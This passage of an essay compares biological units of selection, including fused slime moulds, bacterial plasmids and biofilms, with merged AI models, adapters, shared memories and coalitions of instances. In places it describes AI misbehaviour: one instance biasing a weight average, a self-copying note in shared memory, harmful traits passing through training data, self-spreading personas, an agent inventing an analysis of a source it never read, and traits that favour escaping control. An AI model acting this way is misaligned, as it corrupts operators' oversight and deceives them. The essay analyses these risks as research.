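*Physarum* also shows a simple form of learning called habituation. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which moulds had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. They hesitated at first, but over five days they reacted less and less. They still avoided caffeine, so they had not merely become tired or less sensitive to everything.

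Vogel and Dussutour (2016) asked whether fusion could pass on such a response in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*. They trained some moulds to ignore salt and left others untrained. They then fused moulds in groups of two to four and gave them a salted bridge to cross. Pairs of one trained and one untrained mould crossed about as readily as pairs of two trained moulds.

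To test whether mixed pairs crossed quickly only because the trained mould led the way, Vogel and Dussutour separated some fused pairs after one hour and others after three, then tested the untrained moulds alone. Those separated after one hour still avoided the salt, while those separated after three hours ignored it. By three hours, a vein had formed where the two moulds met, according to CNRS's press release *The blob can learn and teach*.

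In 2016, nobody knew what the vein carried. Aurèle Boussard, Dussutour and colleagues reported in 2019 that moulds absorb salt during training, and that untrained moulds made to absorb salt behave as if they had learned. The transferred memory may therefore be the salt itself.

This kind of merge differs from averaging, as a simple calculation with Price's equation shows. Give a trained mould a score of 1 for ignoring salt and an untrained one a score of 0. If two such moulds fuse, separate after three hours and both now ignore salt, the average rises from 0.5 to 1. Each mould has one successor, so the selection term is

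$$\frac{1\times 1+1\times 0}{2}-1\times 0.5=0$$

The transmission term accounts for the whole rise. If fusion had averaged the two moulds' responses, both would have ended at 0.5 and the population's average would not have changed. Averaging would also have removed the difference between the two moulds, but the slime moulds instead both ended up with one partner's response.

The moulds in this experiment were clones, so genetic tests could not have identified which one had learned. Vogel and Dussutour knew because they had kept track of the training. Dussutour told CNRS News that she wanted to test whether two moulds with different training could exchange what they had learned and each keep both responses. The biologist Daniel Rozen asked in a commentary whether some moulds might cheat by taking information while withholding their own.

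### Comb jellies with one nervous system and two origins

Comb jellies are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. In 2024 Kei Jokura and colleagues reported in *Rapid physiological integration of fused ctenophores* that injured comb jellies of the species *Mnemiopsis leidyi* could fuse overnight. The team cut pieces from pairs of animals and held the wounded sides together, and nine of ten pairs fused.

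The two animals soon behaved much like one. Touching one side made the whole fused body contract. Within about two hours, 95% of the muscle contractions on the two sides happened together. Food that entered one mouth moved into the other animal's digestive canals.

But the animals had merged only their physiology, and the cells in each half still descended from that animal's own fertilised egg. The experiment followed nerves, muscles and digestion but did not measure offspring, so it gives no reason to treat the fused pair as one parent.

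In 1852 the biologist T. H. Huxley defined an individual animal as everything that comes from one egg, which would make the fused comb jellies two individuals. His grandson Julian Huxley objected in 1912 that this definition would make identical twins one person. He preferred to count bodies that work as a unit, and by that standard the fused pair looks like one individual.

In his dissertation, *Essays on Biological Individuality* (2014), Booth argues that the two Huxleys were describing different things: an organism, which takes in resources and maintains itself, and a Darwinian individual, which can take part in natural selection. The fused comb jellies seem to be one organism, but fusing does not by itself make them one Darwinian individual. Similarly, two AI instances that read each other's text as they write might work as one system yet leave separate successors when the job ends.

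### Why biologists can count smaller parts

Fusion makes it hard to count bodies, but the smaller parts often remain countable. The reasoning has three steps:

1. When two bodies fuse, their cells or nuclei normally stay distinct.
2. Each new cell or nucleus then comes from one earlier cell or nucleus, by division.
3. An observer who can identify the lines, usually from their DNA, can therefore count descendants without dividing a fused body's offspring between its founders by convention.

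Suppose colonies X and Y fuse and produce 30 larvae from their eggs. If genetic tests show that 24 larvae developed from eggs of X's genotype and six from eggs of Y's, then X has 24 offspring on the mother's side and Y has six. We don't need a rule for sharing credit, such as counting 15 larvae for each colony or all 30 for each.

Sex is an exception, because fertilisation fuses two nuclei. Even there, each gene copy normally comes from one earlier copy in one parent. Biologists can either assign parents equal shares in their young, which most parents have, or move down another level and count genes.

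Even in biology, this method works only for traits that the countable parts carry. Someone could follow every nucleus in a fused *Physarum* and still miss how an untrained mould came to ignore salt, if the learned response travelled in the fluid rather than in the nuclei. To trace that trait, the observer needs a record of which moulds learned what.

### Averaged weights and pooled notes

Averaging weights leaves no lower unit of this kind. If one parent model has 0.58 for some weight and the other has 0.44, the merged model has 0.51 and keeps neither original value. No smaller part is inherited intact, because every layer and every individual weight is an average.

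Stored copies of the parent models may help to reconstruct the merge, but they don't survive inside the merged model the way nuclei survive inside a fused fungus. Someone still has to decide how much of the merged model's success to credit to each parent.

Some merging methods take certain numbers from one parent without blending them. With a base value of 0.50, TIES-Merging would keep only the first parent's upward change, giving a merged value of 0.58 at full scale. A merge that copied entire layers from different parents would keep larger pieces intact.

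Even if such pieces can be counted, selection may not act on them. A *Neurospora* nucleus carries a full set of genes and can found a new fungus, but a single weight has little consistent effect outside its network. A tally of surviving weights might therefore be almost useless for predicting which behaviours will spread. A whole layer or group of layers is a better candidate for a unit of selection if it keeps a similar effect in several models.

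Averaging also changes how an instance could exploit the others. In a fused fungus, cheating nuclei can keep gaining on their partners because both kinds remain in the body. After an average, all participants receive the same weights, so competition between their old versions stops, unless someone has kept them running. An instance could still bias the average before it is made. Suppose nine instances return 0.50 for a weight and a tenth returns 1.50. The average is

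$$\frac{9\times 0.50+1.50}{10}=0.60$$

All ten instances now inherit a change that only one of them supplied. This resembles a germline takeover, but the merged model contains no separate lineage that would identify the instance responsible. A server that kept what each instance sent back could identify it.

Pooled notes with recorded authors are more like the fused fungus. Suppose A1 and M write to a shared memory, and a successor later retrieves eight entries, six by A1 and two by M. Even if the successor has no single parent, an observer can trace each entry to its author and count how many later instances retrieve it. The observer can also use the record to find an instance that reads a lot and writes nothing, which is the kind of cheating Rozen asked about in slime moulds.

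The comparison with nuclei is imperfect because a note cannot start an instance by itself. Counting notes shows which notes are spreading, but those may not come from the instances that are leaving successors. Once an instance has blended several entries into a summary, their advice, like the salt in *Physarum*, may keep affecting behaviour after its source can no longer be identified.

AI systems also lack a close equivalent of *fuhc*. Merging weights usually works only between models with a common ancestor, but this limit is technical, and a model with a harmful habit may still merge smoothly with a close relative. Plain-text notes are even less restricted, since instances of unrelated models can read them. The approval step that Cuadros and colleagues propose for shared memories could keep out some harmful entries, but it would have to judge each entry's content, whereas *fuhc* matching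 requires only a shared version of a gene.

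## Genes, adapters and memories that pass between individuals

When sea squirts or fungi fuse, whole cells or nuclei mix. Bacteria exchange much smaller pieces, often only a few genes, and remain separate cells. The adapter that A1 passed to M was also a small piece. With horizontal transfer of this kind, selection could act on the piece, whichever individuals carry it.

### How bacteria exchange genes

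A bacterium has a single parent, the cell that divided to produce it, but it can also acquire DNA from other cells. Many bacteria contain plasmids, which are pieces of DNA that replicate separately from the chromosome, and some plasmids carry the genes for passing a copy to a neighbouring cell. Viruses that infect bacteria sometimes pick up DNA from one host and deliver it to the next. Many bacteria also take in DNA that dead cells have released.

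Koonin (2016), in *Horizontal gene transfer*, writes that bacteria may take in free DNA partly as food. But some bacteria protect the incoming DNA from digestion, and some prefer DNA from close relatives, which suggests that uptake evolved at least partly to exchange genes. Koonin also describes "gene transfer agents", disabled viruses that carry random fragments of a bacterium's own chromosome to other cells. They let a cell donate genes but not receive any.

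These exchanges give a gene a different history from the cell it is in. Suppose a gut bacterium acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from a soil bacterium. After twenty rounds of division, it has about a million descendants, all with the gene. These cells descend from earlier gut bacteria, but their resistance gene descends from copies in soil bacteria.

Biologists can draw a separate tree for each gene by comparing its sequence across species, and for bacteria these trees rarely match exactly. In the groups whose genomes change fastest, a genome gains and loses several genes in the time an average gene takes to change by one letter. In 2006 a team published a tree of life based on 31 proteins found in nearly all organisms. Critics called it a "tree of 1%" because it described the history of so few of a typical microbe's genes.

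### The gene's-eye argument

Dawkins made the best-known case for the gene as the unit of selection in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), with sexual animals mainly in mind:

1. For selection to build an adaptation over many generations, something has to last that long, in the form of copies.
2. Sex breaks up a deer's particular combination of genes in every generation, but a single gene can pass on intact for thousands of generations.
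3. So deer are temporary carriers, and selection preserves genes.

The second step fails for bacteria that only divide, because they pass on the whole genome together, so it lasts as long as any gene in it. The step does hold for genes that move between cells by horizontal transfer. For example, a resistance gene on a plasmid can outlast the line of cells where it arose.

It can even spread while harming the cells that carry it. Let *p* be the fraction of cells with some plasmid, and let *g* be the daily growth rate of cells without it. The plasmid slows its carriers' growth by *k*. Each carrier also infects other cells at a rate of *β* per day, multiplied by the fraction of cells that are still free of the plasmid. The carriers' rate of increase minus that of the free cells is

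$$\big[g-k+\beta(1-p)\big]-\big[g-\beta p\big]=\beta-k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(\beta-k)$$

The plasmid spreads whenever *β* is greater than *k*. With *β* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, it spreads from 1% to 99% of cells in about 46 days, and the whole population ends up growing more slowly than before. A plasmid that never moves between cells but raises its carriers' growth rate by 0.2 per day would take exactly as long. Someone who recorded only how common a plasmid was could not tell whether it spread by helping its carriers or by infecting new cells.

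### Why cells still matter

The main reply is that most of the genome still descends with the cell. In *The Turbulent Network Dynamics of Microbial Evolution* (2015), Koonin points out that cell division always produces a tree, and that copying DNA does too until pieces from different sources recombine. He and his colleagues compared thousands of gene trees and found that the consensus tree of the nearly universal genes explains almost 40% of the variation in the trees' shapes. The rest looked largely like random exchange, so descent with the cell is the strongest single pattern, though it explains less than half of the variation.

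Koonin adds that we can call a gene's movement "horizontal" only by comparing it with a tree of cells. Transfer can also benefit the cells, because small clonal populations gradually accumulate slightly harmful mutations and an incoming gene can replace a damaged one. Koonin thinks that bacteria have domesticated some plasmids and viruses for this purpose.

The gene's-eye argument is strong for the parts of a genome that often move between cells and adds little for the rest. Counting genes and counting cells give the same forecast for a gene that almost never moves. But for a gene on a fast-moving plasmid, counting only the offspring of the original carriers gives the wrong forecast, as the example with *β* and *k* shows.

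### What relatedness means when genes move

Many bacteria release substances that help their neighbours, such as enzymes that break down food. Biologists call these public goods. A cell that makes none saves the cost and still benefits, so non-producers should take over unless the help goes mainly to other producers. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when helping will spread:

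$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness. For bacteria, *r* can be the chance that the recipient has the gene for helping if the helper has it, minus that chance if the helper doesn't.

For animals in the same family, a single relatedness value usually applies to most of the genome. Horizontal transfer changes that, because two unrelated cells may come to share only a plasmid. The philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed out in *Gene mobility and the concept of relatedness* (2014) that if cells can gain genes during their lives, an observer also has to specify when to compare them.

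An example shows how much the timing matters. Cells meet in random pairs, and some carry a plasmid with a gene for a public good. If only one cell in a pair has the plasmid, it has a 50% chance of passing a copy to the other.

| When the observer looks at each cell | Relatedness if 10% have the plasmid at first | Relatedness if 90% have it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Both cells before transfer | 0 | 0 |
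| Both cells after transfer | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Helper before transfer, recipient after | 0.45 | 0.05 |

These figures are for the gene on the plasmid. For genes on the chromosome, relatedness is zero throughout.

Birch argues for comparing the helper's genes when it helps with the recipient's genes at the end of its life cycle, as in the last row, because help spreads a gene only if the recipient later passes that gene on. Suppose a cell feeds its neighbour at noon, and the neighbour receives the plasmid at one o'clock and divides at two. The neighbour had no copy of the gene at noon, but the offspring that the food made possible all have one.

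If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, selection favors it when 10% of cells have the plasmid (0.45 × 3 = 1.35) but not when 90% do (0.05 × 3 = 0.15). Scott, West and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion with a fuller model in *Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?* Transfer raises relatedness appreciably only while plasmids are rare, because a common plasmid has few cells left to infect. Scott and colleagues expect plasmids to evolve to be either rare and cooperative or common and uncooperative.

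### Does transfer keep bacteria cooperative?

Dimitriu, Lotton and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic information transfer promotes cooperation in bacteria*, tested the idea with simulations and engineered bacteria. They separately controlled whether a cell secreted a public good and whether its plasmid could move between cells. In a well-mixed culture, a mobile plasmid had an advantage whether or not it carried the gene for the public good. When the researchers divided the population into small groups, transfer specifically favoured cooperation, because it put the gene into the neighbours that received the help. A cooperative gene could then spread even if it started out rare.

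But a plasmid can also cheat, by lacking the cooperative gene. Mc Ginty, Rankin and Brown (2011), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer and The Evolution of Bacterial Cooperation*, modelled a population with both kinds of plasmid. A cooperative plasmid can turn a cheating cell into a producer by infecting it, but the uncooperative plasmid also spreads and avoids the burden of production, so the same conflict reappears between plasmids. Scott and colleagues explain that plasmids that use the same copying machinery cannot stably share a cell. The cooperative plasmid may therefore be unable to establish itself in a cell that already has the uncooperative one.

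If transfer were the usual reason that cooperation lasts, genes for public goods should be especially common on plasmids, and some earlier work had reported that they were. Dewar, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmids do not consistently stabilize cooperation across bacteria*, looked for this pattern in 51 species, using genes for secreted proteins as a stand-in for public goods. These genes were no more likely to be on plasmids than on chromosomes, or on more mobile plasmids than on less mobile ones. The exception was genes that help bacteria cause disease, which were more often on plasmids in species that infect a wide range of hosts.

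Secreted proteins are an imperfect stand-in for cooperative genes, and Dewar, Belcher, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Genes for cooperation are not more likely to be carried by plasmids*, repeated the test with a tool that finds more kinds of cooperative gene. Across 4,648 genomes from 146 species, such genes were more likely to be on chromosomes. This is probably because bacteria multiply by dividing, so a cell's neighbours are often its clones and already share its genes.

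The experiment and the surveys are compatible. Dewar and colleagues' own model suggests that transfer can help a cooperative gene invade but has less effect on whether it lasts. A gene's current location is also indirect evidence, since the gene could have arrived on a plasmid and later moved into the chromosome. Still, the surveys are strong evidence against mobile genes being the usual basis of cooperation in bacteria.

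### Pieces that move between AI systems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in *PNAS* in April 2026, explicitly compares gene exchange with AI. A bacterium that acquires a resistance gene doesn't have to wait for the right mutation. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper argues that adapters and merges could likewise let AI systems keep useful changes and recombine them. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the paper also suggests that a language model could predict which function would help it survive, then find code for that function and add it to itself.

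The comparison is strongest for adapters, which operators already exchange. The suggestion about self-directed search is about what AI systems might do, and most of the self-improving systems the paper discusses run in test environments under human oversight.

A piece that moves between AI systems can spread in the same two ways as a plasmid. An adapter that makes an assistant better at tax returns helps its carriers if operators keep good assistants running and fork them more often. In the notation used for plasmids, *k* is negative. A note in a shared memory could instead contain the instruction "Copy this note into every folder you open." An instance that obeys wastes time, and its operator may shut it down early, but by then the note is in folders that other instances read. Here *k* is positive and *β* may be larger. A persona prompt, a text that gives a model a particular character,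 could spread either way.

Cuadros and colleagues treat memory entries explicitly as variants under selection. They distinguish four kinds of filter that can decide which entries last:

- Nothing checks the entries, so any plausible entry may persist, including a false one.
- Automatic tests decide, which works for qualities that people can measure.
- People write principles and software applies them.
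- A person or an agreed process approves each entry.

Their system's records do show filtering. Reviewers failed one version of the register because of defects, and a revised version later passed. After an agent invented an analysis of a source it had not read, the operator approved a new rule that agents should abstain rather than make things up. These records show variation and choice, but they are few, and nobody measured how often later instances retrieved each entry or what happened to the instances that used it. They are therefore only modest evidence for selection, and they don't show that some entries leave more copies because of what they say.

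### Traits that pass through training data

A trait can also pass between models without any file or readable message that contains it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on it. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Models also picked up a tendency to give harmful answers this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

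The effect appeared when the two models came from the same base model and usually disappeared when they didn't. A short calculation shows why ancestry matters. Let both models start from weights *W*₀, and let the teacher have moved to *W*₀ + *δ*. For a small *δ*, the teacher's output on some input differs from the student's by about *Jδ*, where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to copy the teacher's output changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is a small step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the change by the direction *δ*:

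$$\delta^{\mathsf T}\big(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

The result is never negative, so a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher's preferences about animals. If the student started from unrelated weights, the difference in outputs would no longer come from *δ* alone and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a single small training step. Neither version guarantees that the student will acquire any particular trait.

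Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, 2025) traced much of it to the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually did the same.

Subliminal learning is a problem for the view that the unit of selection is always a transferable piece. The student gains a trait, but there is no separate part that an observer could count as it moves from host to host. Subliminal learning also requires training. When Cloud and colleagues merely placed the numbers in a model's context, the model did not acquire the preference, so instances with frozen weights that read one another's notes should not acquire traits this way.

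### Personas that seem to spread themselves

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described personas that appeared to spread with the help of their users. From the spring of 2025, many people, mostly users of OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported that their chatbot had "awakened". The personas resembled one another and often talked about spirals and recursion. Some users posted prompts online, often written by the chatbot, to bring out a similar persona in another conversation. Lopez called these prompts "seeds", and used "spores" for texts meant to preserve a particular persona so that someone could restore it elsewhere. She called the personas parasitic because some users seemed to neglect their own interests while promoting them.

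If this account is right, the persona prompt resembles an infectious plasmid. Even if the conversation that produced it ends and the user is worse off, the text starts similar conversations elsewhere.

Her evidence consists largely of public posts, which do not show how many people tried a seed or how often it worked. People who had an uneventful conversation had little reason to post about it. More importantly, the personas may be alike because the same model tends to produce the same character when users press it about consciousness. Two similar personas would then have arisen separately from the same weights, rather than one descending from the other.

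Shared quirks could help distinguish copying from independent origin. If two prompts contain the same odd misspelling, one probably derives from the other or both from a common source, whereas a shared theme such as spirals proves little. To show selection, researchers would need evidence of copying and also evidence that differences between the prompts affect how often people copy them. Lopez's report is a good reason to look for such evidence, but it doesn't supply it.

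### Counting by copies and counting by adapters

Suppose A's readiness of 1.0 to start further copies came entirely from its adapter, and M's readiness rises from 0.4 to 1.0 after A1 passes the adapter to M. M now has A's trait without descending from A.

Average readiness has risen from 0.6 among A, B and C to 1.0 among A1, A2 and M. The Price equation divides that rise differently depending on whether the observer counts copies or adapters. Counting copies gives A two successors and gives B and C half of M each. To count adapters, the observer treats each instance as having one slot for the adapter that sets its readiness. All three slots now contain a copy of A's adapter.

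| | Counting copies | Counting adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Successors from A | 2 | 3 |
| Successors from B and C together | 1 | 0 |
| Rise due to selection | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rise due to transmission | 0.2 | 0 |

The first observer sees M's jump to 1.0 as a change in the offspring of B and C during transmission, while the second counts it as the adapter's third success.

The two counts can also differ on what has survived. If the operator finds A1 and A2 too eager to start copies and deletes both, A has no descendants left, but its adapter is still running in M. Tracking the adapter is better for predicting how ready the remaining instances are to start copies, while tracking the copies is better for predicting anything that M inherited from B and C, such as its notes.

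The adapter count looks tidier partly because the adapter is assumed to work equally well everywhere. If it raised M only to 0.7, the average would end at 0.9. The adapter would still have three successors, but the second observer would need a transmission term of −0.1 to account for the adapter's weaker effect in a new host. Counting pieces becomes less predictive as a piece's effect depends more on the rest of the instance.

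### Where the comparison with bacteria fails

Bacteria have evolved ways of favouring some DNA, but they do not choose genes for their future effects. Engineers often install an adapter for a stated purpose, and *Evolvable AI* suggests that a model might one day do the same for itself. An adapter may therefore spread because it is expected to be useful, before any model has succeeded or failed with it.

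People can also test a piece before they let it spread. Müller and colleagues recommend recording where adapters and merges come from and reviewing them. But screening is itself a form of selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports their warning that imperfect control over reproduction will most strongly favour traits that help to escape that control. A reviewer who approves every adapter that passes a fixed test will also approve any whose faults appear only in situations the test doesn't cover.

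An operator can install one adapter in a thousand AI instances overnight, or replace all their weights and memories at once, whereas a plasmid carries only a small part of what a bacterium inherits and moves from cell to cell. Once every instance has the adapter, *p* in the plasmid equation is 1 and the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so selection between having the adapter and lacking it stops.

Finally, an operator can often undo a transfer on purpose by detaching an adapter from every instance, whereas a bacterium may lose a plasmid by chance. Some influence may remain, as with a deleted memory entry. For example, if a developer has fine-tuned a related model on M's output, that model may keep some of the trait after the operator removes the adapter.

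## When a coalition of instances counts as one individual

At the end of the example with A, B and C, the operator connected A1, A2 and M to a common memory. If she also judges their work jointly, she will probably keep all three or shut down all three. In that case they form a coalition, a set of instances that pool memory, updates or rewards and succeed or fail largely together. But a shared fate doesn't make a coalition a unit of selection, since a string quartet also succeeds or fails as a whole and leaves no successor quartets.

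### Two meanings of group fitness

In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two ways of measuring how well a group does. As *A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains, the first counts the members a group produces, and the second counts the new groups it produces. The philosopher Samir Okasha later showed how far the two can diverge, using two groups that each produce twelve individuals but divide them into different numbers of new groups. The second and third rows of this table follow his example. Each coalition starts with twelve instances.

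| What the operator does | Members afterwards | New coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Forks the instances until 120 share the one memory | 120 | 0 |
| Splits the twelve into four coalitions of three, each with a copy of the memory | 12 | 4 |
| Splits the twelve into three coalitions of four, each with a copy of the memory | 12 | 3 |

The coalition that kept forking did ten times as well as the other two by the first measure, but by the second it has only grown, without producing any offspring.

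The first measure helps predict which kinds of instance will become common when group membership affects how well an instance does, and the second helps predict which kinds of coalition will become common. Biologists often have evidence for only one of the two. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, for example, classifies metastases (tumours that have spread to new sites) as a case of the first kind of group selection, but leaves open whether they are also a case of the second.

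*The genetical theory of multilevel selection* argues that the two counts need not conflict. It measures any unit by its reproductive value, which is its expected long-term genetic contribution, and a group's value is the sum of its members' values. Suppose every coalition has the same computing budget and therefore leaves the same number of descendants, whatever its size. Each member then has a value of ⅓ in a coalition of three and ¼ in a coalition of four. The total value is 12 × ⅓ = 4 in the second row of the table and 12 × ¼ = 3 in the third, which matches the number of coalitions. If every instance leaves the same number of descendants instead, both rows total 12, the number of instances.

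This removes the contradiction for anyone who can forecast the long run. But it doesn't show that a coalition reproduces, because the 120 instances in the first row could have a very high total value even if a second coalition never formed.

### How groups became individuals

An animal's distant ancestors were single cells that reproduced for themselves. Its cells still divide, but a liver cell's descendants die with the body. Biologists call this kind of change an evolutionary transition in individuality. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* describes an influential model in which the transition is a shift from the first kind of group fitness to the second.

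The biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two types in 2000. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, as when related cells formed the first animals. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners, as when one ancient microbe began living inside another and the pair became the first complex cell. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* notes that relatives need a life cycle that lets the group reproduce, while unrelated partners also need a way to be passed on together, so that neither benefits from abandoning the other. Unrelated partners may not stay equal. In the complex cell, one became the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

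A coalition of forks from one instance would be fraternal, and a coalition of models from several companies would be egalitarian. Starting out identical might make it easier for forks to become one individual. In Hamilton's rule, identical copies have a relatedness of 1, so helping spreads whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. But *Design for an Individual* points out that relatedness explains cooperation only once the relatives are already interacting in the right way. It doesn't explain how they came to live in groups, or how those groups came to have offspring.

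Biologists and philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a group has become one individual. In 2009 Queller and Joan Strassmann suggested looking for a lot of cooperation and very little conflict. A group with a lot of both is a society. The test doesn't require relatedness or physical contact, so it can apply to software. Its weakness here is that it depends only on how the parts behave now, not on descent. The fused comb jellies might pass it, though nobody has shown that they have joint offspring.

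The philosopher Ellen Clarke, who thought it urgent to choose among definitions of the individual, proposed in 2013 to look for mechanisms instead. She called mechanisms policing if they limit selection among a group's parts, as when honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, and demarcation if they help selection act between groups. A single-celled stage does both, as it did for the *Neurospora* colonies that each grew from one spore. Recognition genes like *fuhc* also help. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* describes the same process in the evolution of bodies, where groups can become organisms if selection between them produces ways to suppress disruptive selection within them.

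Rainey's requirement is more basic. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* holds that a new individual needs a parent–offspring map for the whole, so that groups vary, produce new groups and pass on group traits. Companies, for example, vary and compete, and many police their members, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. Clarke's mechanisms affect how strongly selection acts on groups compared with their parts, but without Rainey's map there is no lineage of groups for selection to act on.

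### When the surroundings make a group reproduce

How groups first acquire offspring is a puzzle. Reproduction is a complicated trait, which suggests that selection among groups built it, but selection of that kind needs groups that already reproduce. Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey proposed a way out in 2020, called ecological scaffolding, in which the environment supplies the missing reproduction. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates it with bacteria in a pond:

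1. The cells need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by clinging to reeds.
2. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. The reeds stand apart, so the mats stay separate and can differ.
3. A mat eventually becomes too heavy and collapses, which leaves a vacant reed.
4. A cell from another mat colonises the reed and founds a new mat that resembles its source.

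The mats now have parents and offspring, although no cell has evolved any ability to form a reproducing group. Suppose a living mat sends out one successful coloniser every 15 days on average. A mat of fast-growing cells that collapses after 10 days leaves about 0.67 new mats (10/15), while a mat of slower cells that lasts 30 days leaves two. The slow cells therefore spread from reed to reed, even though fast cells would outcompete them inside any mat that contained both kinds.

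Rainey also reports an experiment in which people supplied the scaffold. His colleagues mixed red and green versions of one bacterium in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities, transferred two samples of about 100 cells from each to fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds, because green cells grow slightly faster. When they chose the communities with the most even mix of colours, the mixture survived.

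Heredity in these communities was poor at first. A sample of 100 cells from an even mix typically misses an even split by about 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05), and green then outgrows red. Rainey expects continued selection to improve heredity. In his hypothetical example, one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent, until a mutation that makes red cells interact with green ones raises the figure to half. If each community has two offspring and only those that closely resemble their parent survive, communities with the mutation leave an average of one surviving offspring per round, compared with 0.2 for the others. They therefore gain fivefold on the others each round and 125-fold in three. After enough such changes, the communities might keep their mixture without anyone selecting for it. Models support this, but this experiment didn't demonstrate it.

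*Design for an Individual* raises two difficulties. The theory starts from surroundings that happen to be suitable, and group members may evolve to undermine their groups, for instance by dispersing too readily.

AI coalitions can get suitable surroundings more easily than bacteria can, because an operator can create those surroundings on purpose. She might run twenty teams in separate workspaces, close the ten worst each month and duplicate the ten best with their memories. The teams would have offspring even if no instance could copy anything. This would be familiar to biologists, since *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* notes that people often impose the second kind of group selection artificially. A duplicated team would also resemble its parent far more closely than a community founded by 100 cells would.

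### Biofilms

A biofilm, such as dental plaque, is a community of microbes that live on a surface in slime they secrete. The cells signal to one another, divide up tasks and withstand antibiotics that would kill them if they lived alone. Many biofilms contain several species, and their members exchange genes. In these respects they resemble a coalition in which models from different companies write to a shared memory and exchange adapters.

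The philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Makmiller Pedroso argued in 2013 and 2015 that such biofilms can be evolutionary individuals. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A biofilm meets its surroundings as a whole, and this affects which genes get copied. It is therefore an interactor in Hull's sense.
2. Its organisation can give it traits that no cell has alone, and new biofilms can have those traits too.
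3. It has no bottleneck and no clear germ line, and it doesn't belong to a single reproductive lineage. Philosophers drew up those requirements with animals in mind.
4. If biofilms are good candidates anyway, the requirements are too strict.

Clarke replied in 2016 that selection acts mainly on the cells. Critics object that biofilms lack clear parents and offspring, because cells leave one film, drift and settle among cells from others. Suppose each new film forms from equal contributions by ten old films chosen at random, and a trait in the new film is the average of their values. The variance among new films will then be only about a tenth of the variance among the old ones, by the same calculation as for pooled weights. A film that resists antibiotics unusually well would therefore leave many descendant cells but hardly any films with similar resistance.

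The critics have the stronger argument about well-mixed biofilms. Being an interactor explains why some cells do better than others, but it doesn't make one film the parent of another. When a clump breaks off and founds a new film by itself, however, the new film has one main parent and may inherit its mixture of species. Whether a biofilm counts as an individual could therefore depend on how it spreads, and mixed membership alone shouldn't disqualify it. For AI coalitions, too, whether new ones start from one old coalition or from many matters more than whether the members are related.

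### Superorganisms, clans and copied teams

Before chatbots, researchers who thought about copied minds mostly had emulations in mind, meaning computer models of particular human brains. In 2010 Carl Shulman, who studied the future of AI, argued that emulations could form "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. His case has four main steps:

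1. Copying is cheap, and copies of one emulation start with the same memories and values.
2. They can therefore trust one another more than strangers can.
3. A group whose members accept deletion, or replacement by a fresh copy, avoids costs that other groups bear.
4. Such groups would be more productive, so competition would favour them.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expected most emulations to be copies of the same thousand or fewer people. All the copies of one person would make up a clan, which might protect its members' reputation and govern them. Many copies would exist only briefly, to do one task.

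These arguments give good reasons to expect copies to cooperate, at least until their experiences and interests diverge. They give weaker reasons to think that a clan of copies reproduces as a unit. A clan that grows from a thousand copies to a million does very well by the first measure of group fitness, but by the second it has no offspring unless it splits into clans that inherit its rules. Calling such a clan one individual repeats Janzen's claim about dandelions. We could explain its success just as well by saying that copies of this type leave more copies, or that operators choose this file more often.

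Hanson also suggested that someone could assemble a team from several clans, train it and then copy the whole team, which would be closer to group reproduction. Its members would trust one another less than clan-mates do, but each new team would have a single parent team and would inherit that team's working relationships. A team whose members differ may therefore be a better candidate for a unit of selection than a clan of identical members.

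Today's companies could move in the same direction. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods might end up in AI systems that people can copy. Someone could install copies elsewhere and recruit new staff, which would give the firm a descendant. Market competition could then select among combinations of business and AI. Rainey presents this as speculation, and adds that such firms would probably hire and keep staff partly for how closely they follow the AI's routines.

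### Instances that share one reward

Current training methods can also give several instances a common interest. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than usual. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* proposes that actions which share a reward can count as belonging to one AI. Its example is two instances that each solve half of a mathematics problem and are both rewarded only if the combined answer is right.

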